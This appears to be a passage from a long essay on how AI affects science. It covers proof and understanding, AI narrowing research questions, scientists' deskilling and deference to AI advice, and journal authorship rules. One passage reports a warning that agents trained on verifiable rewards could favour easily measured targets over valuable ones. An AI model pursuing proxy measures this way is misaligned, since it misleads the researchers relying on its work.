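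Under the priority rule, people should first try to understand findings whose failure would do serious harm or be hard to reverse, findings that many others depend on, and findings that affect which goals science should pursue. With 722 manuscripts released in one day, some rule like this is unavoidable. Formally verified theorems are very unlikely to fail, so how many other findings depend on them will usually matter most.

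### Drugs and materials that work for unknown reasons

The two labels seem to suit medicine as well, since doctors already use some treatments that nobody fully understands, but verification means less there than in mathematics. A theorem holds in every case its statement covers, so the new 3SUM algorithm will work on lists nobody has tried. A clinical trial shows that a drug helped certain patients, at certain doses, for a certain time. To predict what the drug will do in pregnancy, or when combined with another, doctors need more trials or some idea of how it works.

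Some of Eulig's agents had this problem when they claimed that their method for telling two kinds of particle apart worked more widely than it did. The case for the labels is stronger in medicine than in mathematics, because a doctor who uses a verified drug without understanding it may harm someone, while a mathematician who uses a verified theorem that way may miss an insight. "Verified" should always come with the conditions of the test.

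How well engineers need to understand a new material depends largely on whether they can test it under the conditions of use. If a new battery material will go through a thousand charging cycles, they can run a thousand cycles and may not need to know why it lasts. They can't run a fifty-year test on a new alloy for a bridge, so they need a theory of how it ages.

Understanding is also harder to judge for a drug than for a proof. A mathematician can in principle trace a proof back to the axioms, but a pharmacologist may know which protein a drug binds to without knowing why this relieves depression. Whether that finding counts as understood depends on the question, so a useful label would list what people can explain, such as the drug's target, and what they can't.

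### What is proof for?

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026) is the most widely supported statement of what mathematicians want from proof. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. It grew out of a September 2025 conference of about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists at the Lorentz Center in Leiden. A working group of 16 wrote the text and published it on 2 June 2026.

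The declaration says that a proof should make a conclusion as certain as possible and convey why it is true. It also says that anyone should in principle be able to verify an argument without proprietary knowledge or equipment, and that mathematics produces judgement and clarity in people as well as results. Alper and colleagues fear that automation could permanently destroy some of this broader understanding. They also warn that errors can enter when people translate between formal and ordinary mathematics, the risk that the invariant subspace audit examined. Among other measures, they suggest that professional bodies could require human descriptions of the central arguments that AI systems produce. The declaration also reserves authorship for people.

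In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) calls human understanding the product of mathematical work, and theorems and proofs its residue. On this view, AI has taken over the production of theorems and proofs, which was the easiest part to count, and mathematicians who worry about losing that part are worrying about the wrong thing.

One reply is that AI can also explain proofs, as Krenn and Champion's proposed Teacher AI would. The 3SUM case partly supports this, since agents helped Karingula and Lovett find the seven-page version and Claude helped Alman and Vassilevska Williams with their version.

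Lean checks only the proof, so it would accept a correct theorem even if an AI had attached a clear but misleading explanation. People can test an explanation by trying to do something new with it, as Chan and colleagues did when they extended their method to sums of five or more numbers. Such a test takes time and training, even with a good teacher. An explanation that helps one reader may also not help another, which is why Vassilevska Williams wants more people to write their own accounts of the result.

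Yu and Jia (2025) propose that every machine proof should have at least one version of limited size that a verifier can accept, with a measure of how far it departs from the full proof. A journal could require this for publication, but some theorems may have no proof short enough for a person to grasp. Mathematicians would then have to choose between using such theorems under a permanent "verified" label and doing without them.

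## Does AI change which questions scientists ask?

When OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts, mathematicians could choose which to study first, but they were choosing from a collection that a company had produced. Scientists can lose some control over which questions they study without anyone taking it from them, because the decisions that lead to this may each be sensible.

### Many scientists, few models

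*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics who had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers. When exploring research directions, these scientists often asked ChatGPT what to investigate. When developing a specific question, they usually supplied the idea and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. OpenAI ran the study, and people who enrol in such a plan may rely on AI more than their colleagues do. Even so, these scientists chose their questions, sometimes from a list written by a model.

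Suppose ten groups study the same disease and there are five plausible approaches. If each group picks one at random, together they will try about 4.5 of the five on average. Suppose instead that all ten consult a model that always recommends the same approach. If each group follows the advice 70% of the time and otherwise picks at random, the average falls to about 2.8. The recommended approach may be the best choice for each group, but the field will have fewer alternatives in progress if it fails. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that a scientific community can do better when some members pursue the less promising approach. The groups may not notice which approaches are being neglected, because individual researchers may not have an overview of the whole field, as Tomašev and colleagues point out.

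Doshi and Hauser (2024) found a similar trade-off in an experiment on creative writing. They gave some writers story ideas from a language model. Readers rated the resulting stories as more creative on average, but the stories were also more alike. Heidari and Mohseni cite the experiment as evidence that AI narrows ideas.

In later work on research ideas, Bisht and colleagues found that models from different providers tend to converge on similar hypotheses, so switching to another company's model may not add much variety. In a larger study, with ratings from 6,749 scientists, models without a reasoning step produced a narrow set of similar ideas, while reasoning models covered a wider range. Results from older models may therefore overstate how alike the ideas of current ones are. Still, no type of model proposed null hypotheses, which predict no effect, without prompting. This is a real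 gap, since people proposed them more freely.

### Topics in 41 million papers

The largest study of what scientists work on is Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*. It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The team left out computer science and mathematics because researchers in those fields develop AI methods themselves.

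To find papers that used AI, the team trained BERT, an older language model, on articles from AI journals and conferences. They combined one version that read titles with another that read abstracts. Tested against experts' labels, the classifier had an F1-score of 0.875, where 1 would mean it found every AI paper and flagged no others. It identified 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total. The most common methods included support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and neural networks for recognising images. The study is therefore mostly about AI as a tool for analysing data, and its evidence on language models is preliminary.

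Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI could expect to lead a project after 7.33 years, compared with 8.70 for the others.

To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used a model that turns each title and abstract into a point in a space with 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They took a batch of n papers with positions pᵢ, calculated the average position c, and measured the distance from c to the farthest paper:

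KE = max ‖pᵢ − c‖, where c = (1/n) Σ pᵢ

They call this distance the knowledge extent. Its median was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers, and it was smaller in all six fields and in more than 70% of the over 200 subfields.

Hao and colleagues examined why scientists used AI on some topics more than others. AI use was related to the amount of data available on a topic, but hardly at all to the topic's popularity, earlier impact or priority for funders. The team worries that scientists will neglect questions about the origins of natural phenomena, for which data are often scarce.

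Papers that built on the same AI paper also cited each other 22% less often than papers that built on the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues call these groups "lonely crowds". Most pairs that didn't cite each other were far apart in topic, but a few were extremely close, which suggests that some researchers duplicated work without knowing it.

All this evidence is observational. Scientists chose whether to use AI, and those who did may already have been more ambitious or better funded. Someone who publishes many papers also has more chances to publish one that uses AI. These differences probably don't explain all of the gains, because the gains remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers. But they acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. They also can't detect AI use that a paper doesn't mention.

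The paper's title overstates the evidence for narrowing, because the study mainly compares AI papers with other papers, rather than science before AI with science after it. Papers that share a method tend to cluster around the problems it suits, and this might also be true of papers that use electron microscopes. Since AI papers are less than 1% of the total, they could cover a narrow range while science as a whole became broader. We also can't tell from a 4.63% shorter distance how many questions went unasked. The greater danger is that scientists will abandon other questions for ones that suit AI, and the career rewards give them a reason to.

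### More papers, and less information in the prose

The best evidence on language models comes from *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi et al., 2025), which examined 2.1 million preprints and 28,000 peer-review reports. It tracked scientists' output before and after they began drafting papers with language models, and compared it with the output of similar scientists who did not. The adopters' output rose by 23.7% to 89.3%, depending on field and background. Following the same people over time is a stronger design than comparing users with non-users once. But some scientists may have started using a language model because they had several papers ready to write, which would exaggerate the effect.

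More complex writing used to go with better papers. Kusumegi and colleagues found that the use of language models has reversed this relationship and led to many manuscripts that are "linguistically complex but substantively underwhelming". Reviewers can no longer treat sophisticated prose as a sign of careful work.

Reviewers with more papers to read and fewer clues to their quality may fall back on familiar topics or well-known names, which could indirectly affect which questions scientists choose. Heidari and Mohseni cite earlier evidence that it gets harder for new ideas to attract attention as a field publishes more. But Kusumegi and colleagues also found that scientists who adopted language models cited more varied work, including books and newer, less-cited papers. This is evidence against the idea that these models simply lead everyone to the same sources.

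### Problems that suit the tools and their owners

Mol (2026) writes in *How to be a scientist in the age of AI* that AI models are strongest in fields where even the hardest questions have answers that people can verify. One reason is a training method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model is rewarded when an automatic check confirms its answer. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents trained on such tasks could favour whatever is easy to measure, regardless of its value. For example, hospital records list how long each patient stayed but may not show whether patients could look after themselves at home. An agent that searches those records for research questions will find many about length of stay. Tomašev and colleagues say researchers still need to find out whether AI systems consistently prefer certain kinds of ideas.

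The companies that own the models have preferences too. Mol points out that they are competing to impress investors and earn back enormous investments, and that solving hard scientific problems helps with both. Settling a famous conjecture serves these goals better than showing that a cheap drug doesn't work. When the strongest models are available only inside a company, as the one that refuted the 3SUM conjecture was, the company's employees also decide which problems those models attempt.

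Scientists outside AI companies depend on the tools a few suppliers offer, at prices those suppliers set. A supplier that builds good tools for chemistry and poor ones for ecology makes chemistry projects cheaper, even if it doesn't tell anyone what to study. Researchers at poorer universities have even less choice, because access to computing varies greatly between institutions.

Public money may add to the pressure. Aiken and colleagues (2026) note that major funders are prioritizing AI while other research risks losing funding, and that the US government has started the Genesis Mission to speed up science with AI. In Hao and colleagues' data, funding priorities had little to do with where scientists used AI, but most of those data predate this push.

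### Could AI widen the range of questions?

Scientists can ask a model for unusual ideas, and the wider range of ideas from reasoning models suggests that it will sometimes produce them. This helps a group that is stuck, but it may help the field less, because ten groups that ask the same model for an unconventional approach may all get the same one. To pursue different approaches, the groups would have to coordinate or use models that make different suggestions.

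AI can also make neglected questions easier to study. For example, AlphaFold has predicted many protein structures that nobody had measured. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) compared proteins that had no known structure before AlphaFold with proteins whose structures were already known. Basic research on the first group increased by 15 to 40% relative to the second, which shifted attention towards less-studied proteins. Hill and Stein have so far found no such shift in early drug development.

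This result fits Hao and colleagues' finding that AI use depends on where data are available. AlphaFold supplied information about proteins that had none, so researchers could extend their work to them. Hao and colleagues similarly recommend AI systems that help scientists gather new kinds of data instead of only analysing existing data. The narrowing therefore depends partly on which tools people build.

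Another reply is that people were choosing narrowly long before AI. Tomašev and colleagues note that cautious funders tend to reward low-risk proposals, and that reviewers at first rejected many papers that later became famous. In an experiment published in 2016 by Kevin Boudreau and colleagues, randomly assigned reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. *Breaking the gatekeepers*, an essay on research funding, argues that grant review preserves consensus better than it fosters discovery, and proposes AI evaluators designed to look for novelty and promise instead of flaws.

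The criticism of human panels is fair, but panels differ from one another. A scientist whose proposal fails at one agency can try another, where reviewers may have different tastes. If every agency used the same AI model, a proposal that the model undervalued could fail everywhere, even if the model were a better judge than the average panel.

### Science organised around AI evaluators

AI is producing more ideas than laboratories can test, so someone has to decide which ones to pursue. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google survey of more than 600 scientists in which scientists described a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Funders and laboratories will be tempted to let AI rank the ideas.

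Heidari and Mohseni summarise *AI will reorganize science. Will research remain a human enterprise?* (Hochberg and Thrall, 2026) as warning that science may reorganise itself around AI evaluators. For example, a funder might use a model to score proposals. Applicants would then run their drafts through similar models and revise them until the scores rose. Projects that the models scored badly would stop reaching the funder, and scientists would eventually stop planning them. People might still sign every grant decision, but the evaluator would already have influenced which projects they see.

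AI models that evaluate research ideas can also learn from the results of their own influence. *Recognition is not taste* discusses Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback, a training method that uses signals such as citations to teach a model which research ideas are likely to have high impact. The essay objects that this turns a record of what scientists rewarded in the past into a standard for what they should do next. If funders followed the model's advice, the projects it favoured would get more money and probably more citations, and the next version of the model would learn from those citations.

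This can happen without anyone cheating. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which authors and evaluators adapt to each other, and identifies conditions under which evaluators' choices reinforce authors' behaviour. It builds on a 2016 model by Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath, in which weak research methods spread without deliberate misconduct because they help scientists publish. These models show that the process is possible, but not how common it is.

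Research funding shows early signs of change. Yifan Qian, who led a study of US federal grants, says in Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants, study finds* (2026) that language models are already changing how scientists express their ideas and how those ideas are evaluated. Qian expects this to affect the diversity of research.

Some reorganisation could be useful. *AI, agentic models and lab automation for scientific discovery* welcomes a shift towards publishing methods and results in standard, machine-readable formats. Such papers would also be easier for people to check. The danger Hochberg and Thrall describe is greater when scientists change their questions to suit the evaluator than when they change only the format of their papers.

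### Keeping more questions open

Heidari and Mohseni want funders to manage their grants as a portfolio, so that together the projects keep a wide range of questions open. A panel that scores proposals one at a time could fund twenty good projects that all take the same approach. A portfolio manager would compare them and might replace the twentieth with a slightly lower-scoring project that takes a different approach. In the example of the ten groups, a funder would reserve some money for approaches the model did not recommend.

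The funder would need human experts to judge whether projects differ in substance. If it relied on a measure like knowledge extent instead, applicants could score well by describing ordinary projects in unusual language. The experts would also have to decide when to drop an unusual line of work that is making no progress. Tomašev and colleagues, who also favour rewarding research outside the consensus, acknowledge the problem of deciding when to stop.

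Heidari and Mohseni also propose open or publicly governed models for science. Scientists could then influence which fields the models serve, and no company could withdraw the models. Governments have begun to pay for shared computing, for example through the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource. But a public model trained on the same papers as the commercial ones might well suggest the same ideas, and if every laboratory used it, the field could become more uniform. Public control makes suppliers answerable for their choices, but scientists need several different models, or a willingness to ignore their recommendations, to keep research varied.

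## Do scientists lose their skills when AI does the work?

Scientists need skill to judge when to overrule a model's choice of question and to catch mistakes in its analysis. They have mostly gained that skill by doing the work themselves, but AI now does much of it. Experts may lose the skill because they stop using it, newcomers may never gain it, and people who have it may still defer to AI.

Experts may lose a skill, newcomers may never learn it, and people who have it may defer to AI instead of using it. Each problem needs a different test. To find out whether experts lose a skill, researchers have to test them without AI before and after a period of using it, alongside similar experts who never used it. For newcomers, they can randomly assign learners to practise with or without AI and then test everyone without it, preferably weeks later and on new problems. To measure deference, they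 can give wrong AI advice to people who do the task well alone. The remedies may also differ, because extra training helps a beginner but may do nothing for an expert who stops looking carefully when AI is available.

### Learning with AI

The experiment on newcomers closest to scientific work is about programming. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 software developers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Half, chosen at random, had a chat assistant that could write the complete solution on request. Everyone had 35 minutes for two tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

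The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where the research was done. The paper's raw difference of 4.15 points out of 27 implies a slightly smaller gap. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The score gap was widest on debugging, the skill a person needs to find out why an agent's code is wrong. Shen and Tamkin think the developers without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them.

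Screen recordings showed that people used the assistant in very different ways:

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
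| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 86% comes from only two people. The seven who asked only about concepts did about as well as the developers without AI, so careful use seems to have preserved learning rather than improved it. People also chose their own way of working, and the more curious ones might have learned more anyway. The quiz came minutes after the task, so it didn't measure what anyone remembered a month later.

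*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger trial, in school mathematics, with nearly 1,000 students. According to PsyPost, they were in about fifty classrooms of a Turkish high school. Some practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version designed to give hints instead of solutions, and some without AI. During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised scores by 48% and the hint version by 127%. When the students then worked without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. The hint version largely removed this harm, but students who had used it scored only about as well as those who had practised without AI, despite their much higher practice scores.

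Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who had used AI also overestimated how much they had learned. A trainee who makes the same mistake will see no reason to go back and practise.

Larger but less controlled studies of schoolwork suggest the same thing. David Stromberg and two colleagues followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. AI raised their homework scores by 18% and lowered their closed-book exam scores by 20%, PPC Land reports. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a working paper that FutureEd discusses, examined an online learning platform after ChatGPT's release. Students spent less time on problems that AI could solve, and their results improved when they were unsupervised but got worse under supervision.

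But AI can also help people learn. Contractor and Reyes gave some participants in a higher-education experiment an AI assistant, then tested everyone under supervision without it. Those who had used the assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and most of the gain remained a week later. They had spent less time drafting text and more time reading and searching for information. The gains were concentrated among people who asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant write for them lost their advantage once they could no longer use it.

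In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) compares these and other experiments and concludes that AI reliably improves work done with its help, but that its effect on what people can do alone ranges from clearly harmful to clearly beneficial. The effect seems to depend on how much of the thinking people do themselves. Psychologists have long known that some difficulties, such as having to recall a fact or correct one's own mistake, slow people down in practice but make the learning last. An assistant that removes these difficulties can also prevent the learning. Fan calls this explanation a strong candidate but not an established one, because experimenters have randomly assigned only the tools people use, not how much thinking they actually do.

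### Experts who get used to AI

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible polyps on the doctor's screen, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 after it, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

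The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex didn't remove it, but the total number of colonoscopies in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the heavier workload might explain the result (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, although these are rare enough that the study could have missed a difference.

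Three months is a short time for doctors to lose a skill they had practised for 27 years. It seems at least as likely that they still had the skill but had got used to a machine pointing things out, and so looked less carefully on the days it was off.

A Norwegian trial fits that reading. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after it was taken away. The change was not significant, and three of the six got better while three got worse.

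Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, since it appeared while doctors were still using AI on other days. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied on AI much, since it didn't raise their detection rate even when it was on. The trial was also too small to exclude a moderate loss. For now, the evidence that experts lose skills when they use AI comes from one study without a control group, and a better-designed study did not find the effect.

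### Following bad advice

There is clearer evidence that people defer to AI. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, that when the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

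These radiologists could read mammograms, since they were right about four times in five when the advice wasn't misleading. The experiment exaggerates the danger in an ordinary clinic, because the AI was wrong 30% of the time and no patient's treatment depended on the answer. But experts rejected about a fifth of Kosmos's statements, which isn't so far from 30%.

People can also miss problems that an AI fails to flag. Ten British breast-screening readers looked at the same examinations with and without AI. Among cancers the AI had missed, the median share that readers detected fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. A scientist who reads an AI audit that raises no objections faces much the same risk of missing an error.

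Some of this has little to do with AI. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, wrong advice did similar damage whether doctors thought it came from an AI or a human expert. People also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. When 50 physicians worked through difficult cases, the median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

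### What do we know about scientists themselves?

None of these experiments tested scientists doing research. *Generative AI Use in Professional Graduate Thesis Writing*, a 2026 survey of 83 students, studied people closer to that group but wasn't an experiment. Of the 79 students who had used AI for their thesis, 89% had used it to understand and organise the literature, 62% to develop research questions or claims, and 61% to analyse data. Only 34% described it as a tool that wrote for them, while more than twice as many called it an editor that helped them organise their thinking. The survey didn't test what anyone could do without AI, and students who overestimate what they have learned would give the same answers.

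Scientists who warn about deskilling therefore rely on studies of other groups. Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026), many of them at US national laboratories, write in *Position* that overreliance on AI may deskill junior researchers in particular, citing Shen and Tamkin's experiment on programmers. Heidari and Mohseni cite the same experiment. In *How to Craft the Right Language AI Policy For Your Research Group*, the astronomers Ntampaka, Burke-Spolaor and colleagues (2026) cite trials in which people who weren't astronomers performed worse, and gave up more readily, after losing access to AI.

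Some of this probably applies to scientists. Doctoral students in many fields regularly learn new programming libraries, which was the task Shen and Tamkin studied. Many scientists also use AI for statistics they never learned. Shen and Tamkin describe similar behavior in consultants without technical training, who did data science with AI's help but could no longer do it when the AI was gone. There is no obvious reason to expect a biologist to retain the ability.

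The size of the effect on these programmers can't be generalised to doctoral students. A doctorate lasts years, and students have supervisors, give talks and usually want to understand their subject, which could make the loss smaller. But the programmers used a chat assistant based on an old model and had to think about what to ask it. Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss with agents, which need fewer questions from the user. Nobody has measured the effect on the abilities that scientists most need to supervise an agent, such as choosing a good problem or recognising that an approach has failed.

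Fan explains why such measurements are scarce. AI companies can observe millions of conversations, but not whether the users could have done the work alone. Experiments test that, but on about a thousand people at most. Fan proposes linking consenting users' AI usage records to their results on tests taken without AI, while varying whether the AI gives them answers, hints or feedback. A graduate school could try this with a single year's intake.

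### Who will be able to judge AI's work?

An experienced researcher can often see that a result looks too clean, or that a curve has the wrong shape, without being able to say exactly why. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called such knowledge tacit. Bisht and colleagues give examples from research on solid-state batteries, where people who have done the work know which conductivity measurements reflect the sample's shape instead of the material, and which published recipes need adjustments that nobody wrote down.

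People need this knowledge to judge an agent's results, and they can't get it from a manual. They learn it by cleaning data, fixing code and repeating measurements until something looks odd, ideally beside someone who has seen the same thing before. Agents now do much of the data cleaning and code fixing. Professors who trained before language models can supervise agents well because they had this practice, but their students are getting less of it.

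Scientists can lose their skills without anybody choosing it. If an agent repairs a script in ten minutes and a first-year student needs a week, the group saves a week by using the agent. The student might have taken the skill to another laboratory after graduating anyway. Each group keeps the time it saves, but the whole field ends up short of skilled people, perhaps twenty years later, when those who learned the old way retire. Until then the work looks fine because they still catch the mistakes. Economists have begun to model the same problem in companies, and Fan cites early evidence that firms that adopt AI hire fewer junior staff.

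The experiments offer some indirect support. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, and the programmers who used AI fell furthest behind in debugging. But even the most experienced radiologists followed wrong advice more often than not.

Perhaps trainees can learn judgement by supervising agents. They would see far more analyses than earlier students did, and some tacit knowledge becomes obsolete when the instruments it concerns are replaced. The results for the seven inexperienced doctors in the Norwegian trial are mildly encouraging. These doctors found more polyps with AI's help and did no worse after it was removed. But their AI only drew boxes on a screen, and the doctors still steered the instrument and examined the bowel themselves. An agent that delivers a finished analysis gives a trainee much less practice. No trial has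 tested whether people can supervise well if they have never done the work themselves.

### Is AI like a calculator?

The comparison with calculators is fair for many skills. Few researchers compute by hand what their statistical software computes, and research has continued without difficulty. A scientist who forgets the exact command for drawing a graph has lost very little. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz because people can fix syntax errors with a quick search. Earlier tools also gave people time for harder work. Fan describes a long pattern in which machines took over simpler mental work and schools moved on to teaching what machines couldn't do.

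Students now hand over more than calculation. In an Anthropic study of 574,740 student conversations that Fan discusses, the most common kinds of work were creating something new (39.8%) and analysing (30.2%), which educators rank among the most difficult. Someone with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, but an AI agent can also make that decision and write the justification for it.

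An AI's work is also harder to check than a calculator's. A person with a rough sense of numbers will notice when a calculator's answer is a hundred times too large. Sánchez suggests that checking an AI's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, and the same is probably true of checking what an experiment means. If so, scientists who lose the skill of interpreting experiments also become less able to catch the AI's errors.

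The comparison with calculators works for a limited step that the user could have specified and can check easily. It also doesn't support giving beginners unrestricted use of AI, because schools generally teach children to add before letting them rely on a calculator.

### Do the remedies work?

Heidari and Mohseni recommend that early-career researchers work without AI on the parts of research that build skill until senior colleagues judge them competent. The trials support this only indirectly, because they didn't compare people who got AI early with people who got it late. They do show that people can learn better without AI than with a tool that gives answers. Contractor and Reyes's result suggests that a complete ban on AI would deprive some trainees of a useful learning aid.

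A ban on AI is also hard to enforce. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did so despite explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin prevented this in the main study only by moving to another recruitment platform and recording participants' screens. Doctoral students have more reason to learn than paid volunteers, but deadlines may still push them to use AI.

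Heidari and Mohseni also suggest repeating known results by hand. This is appealing because the supervisor knows roughly what should come out, and a trainee who gets something else has to find out why. Shen and Tamkin's unaided group seems to have learned from that kind of struggle. No trial has tested it as a remedy for AI use, and an AI may well be able to supply the answer, since it is already published.

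One reason to hold oral defences is that written work now reveals less about its author's skill. Chirikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, analysed more than 500,000 grades at a large research university from 2018 to 2025 and found that grades rose substantially in courses with more writing and coding, which AI can do. A good thesis is likewise weaker evidence of skill than it used to be. Questioning the author in person recovers some of that evidence, and it may also teach them. Shen and Tamkin cite work on programming courses in which interviewing students about their code helped them learn. But a candidate can rehearse an explanation of an analysis that they couldn't have done.

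Two live exercises would together show whether a candidate lacks a skill or defers to AI, which an ordinary thesis defence can't do. In the first, an examiner could give the candidate an hour to analyse an unfamiliar dataset with a fault in it, without AI. In the second, the examiner could supply a fluent AI analysis containing a serious error and see whether the candidate follows it. The exercises are based on how researchers measure skill loss and deference, but no study has shown that such examinations make better scientists.

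Using AI as a tutor has the most experimental support. Hints prevented most of the harm in the Turkish trial, and the gains that Contractor and Reyes found were associated with explanations. In a trial with 968 participants that Fan reviews, people who practised empathic communication with evaluation and guidance from an AI improved by almost a full standard deviation. But more effort for the learner isn't always better. In a semester-long trial with 329 students, feedback that only prompted reflection led to far fewer revisions than feedback that told students what to change, and a mixture of both worked best.

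Those tutors taught defined skills with fairly clear standards, which research judgement lacks. People also have to choose to use AI as a tutor. Ntampaka and colleagues describe a "Craftsmanship" laboratory that uses AI mainly this way and accepts slower work in exchange. In the Anthropic study, students gave an instruction and received an output with little engagement in about 47% of conversations.

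Doing some work by hand may not be enough to preserve established scientists' skills. After AI arrived, the Polish doctors still performed 648 of their 1,382 examinations without it, and detection fell in those examinations. If AI caused the decline, regular unaided work didn't prevent it, though it did make the decline visible. Sánchez proposes regular audits of what clinicians can do without AI, an idea that still needs testing.

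Teaching people about AI may not stop them from deferring to it. In one trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI received advice from a language model. For half of them, the advice contained serious errors in three of six cases, and these physicians reasoned less accurately than the others. Because all 44 had taken it, the trial can't show whether the course helped.

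## Can an AI be an author, and who answers for its work?

A scientist who can't check an AI agent's analysis can still sign the paper. Signing gives the scientist credit, which universities and funders use when they hire people and award grants. It also identifies who must answer questions about the work and correct it if it is wrong. Usually the same people could take the credit and answer for the work, because whoever had the idea or ran the experiment was also best placed to defend it. An AI system may now have found the result, but it can't answer for it, at least under journals' current rules.

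### What the rules require

Many journals follow the four authorship criteria of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which *Authorship Without Writing* (Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) quotes in full. An author must contribute substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting the data. They must also draft the paper or revise it critically, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for all of the work, which means making sure that any question about its accuracy or integrity is investigated and resolved. People who meet only some of the criteria belong in the acknowledgements.

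ICMJE (2026) added Section V, on AI, to its recommendations in January. The part for authors, *Use of AI by Authors*, bars them from listing AI tools as authors because the tools cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. Humans are therefore responsible for any submitted material that involved AI. The JAMA Network, a group of medical journals, repeated the principle in August, according to NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026).

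The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, has held the same position since 2023. It adds that an AI tool can't declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright and licences because it is not a legal entity.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a major publisher of computer science, requires every author to be "an identifiable human being" who has made a substantial intellectual contribution and takes full responsibility for the whole work (ACM, 2023). It allows pseudonyms if it knows how to reach the person, but it does not allow collective authorship. ACM has since relaxed its rules on disclosing AI help with writing. It still holds all named authors accountable for problematic content whatever its source, according to the updated text in SIGCSE TS's *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*. The full title of a commentary on the change,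 *ACM's New AI Policy Is Almost Right* (2026), adds that the problem is unaccountable papers, not AI-written ones.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* goes further than ICMJE or COPE. Its authorship clause reserves credit as well as responsibility for humans, on the ground that AI "may obscure, but does not replace, the collective human labor behind a result". Unlike ICMJE's stated reason for excluding AI, this one would still apply if an AI system could one day answer for its work, because the system would still have learned from centuries of other people's mathematics.

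### Two companies credit their models

In early August 2026, OpenAI released ten results on open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. An unreleased version of its Astra model found the arguments, at a cost of about $2,000, and people then used the same model to prepare the manuscripts. OpenAI argued in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that attribution should reflect how a result came about. It wrote that claiming human authorship of a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent both the system's contribution and human intellectual work. OpenAI's staff took responsibility for the proofs being correct.

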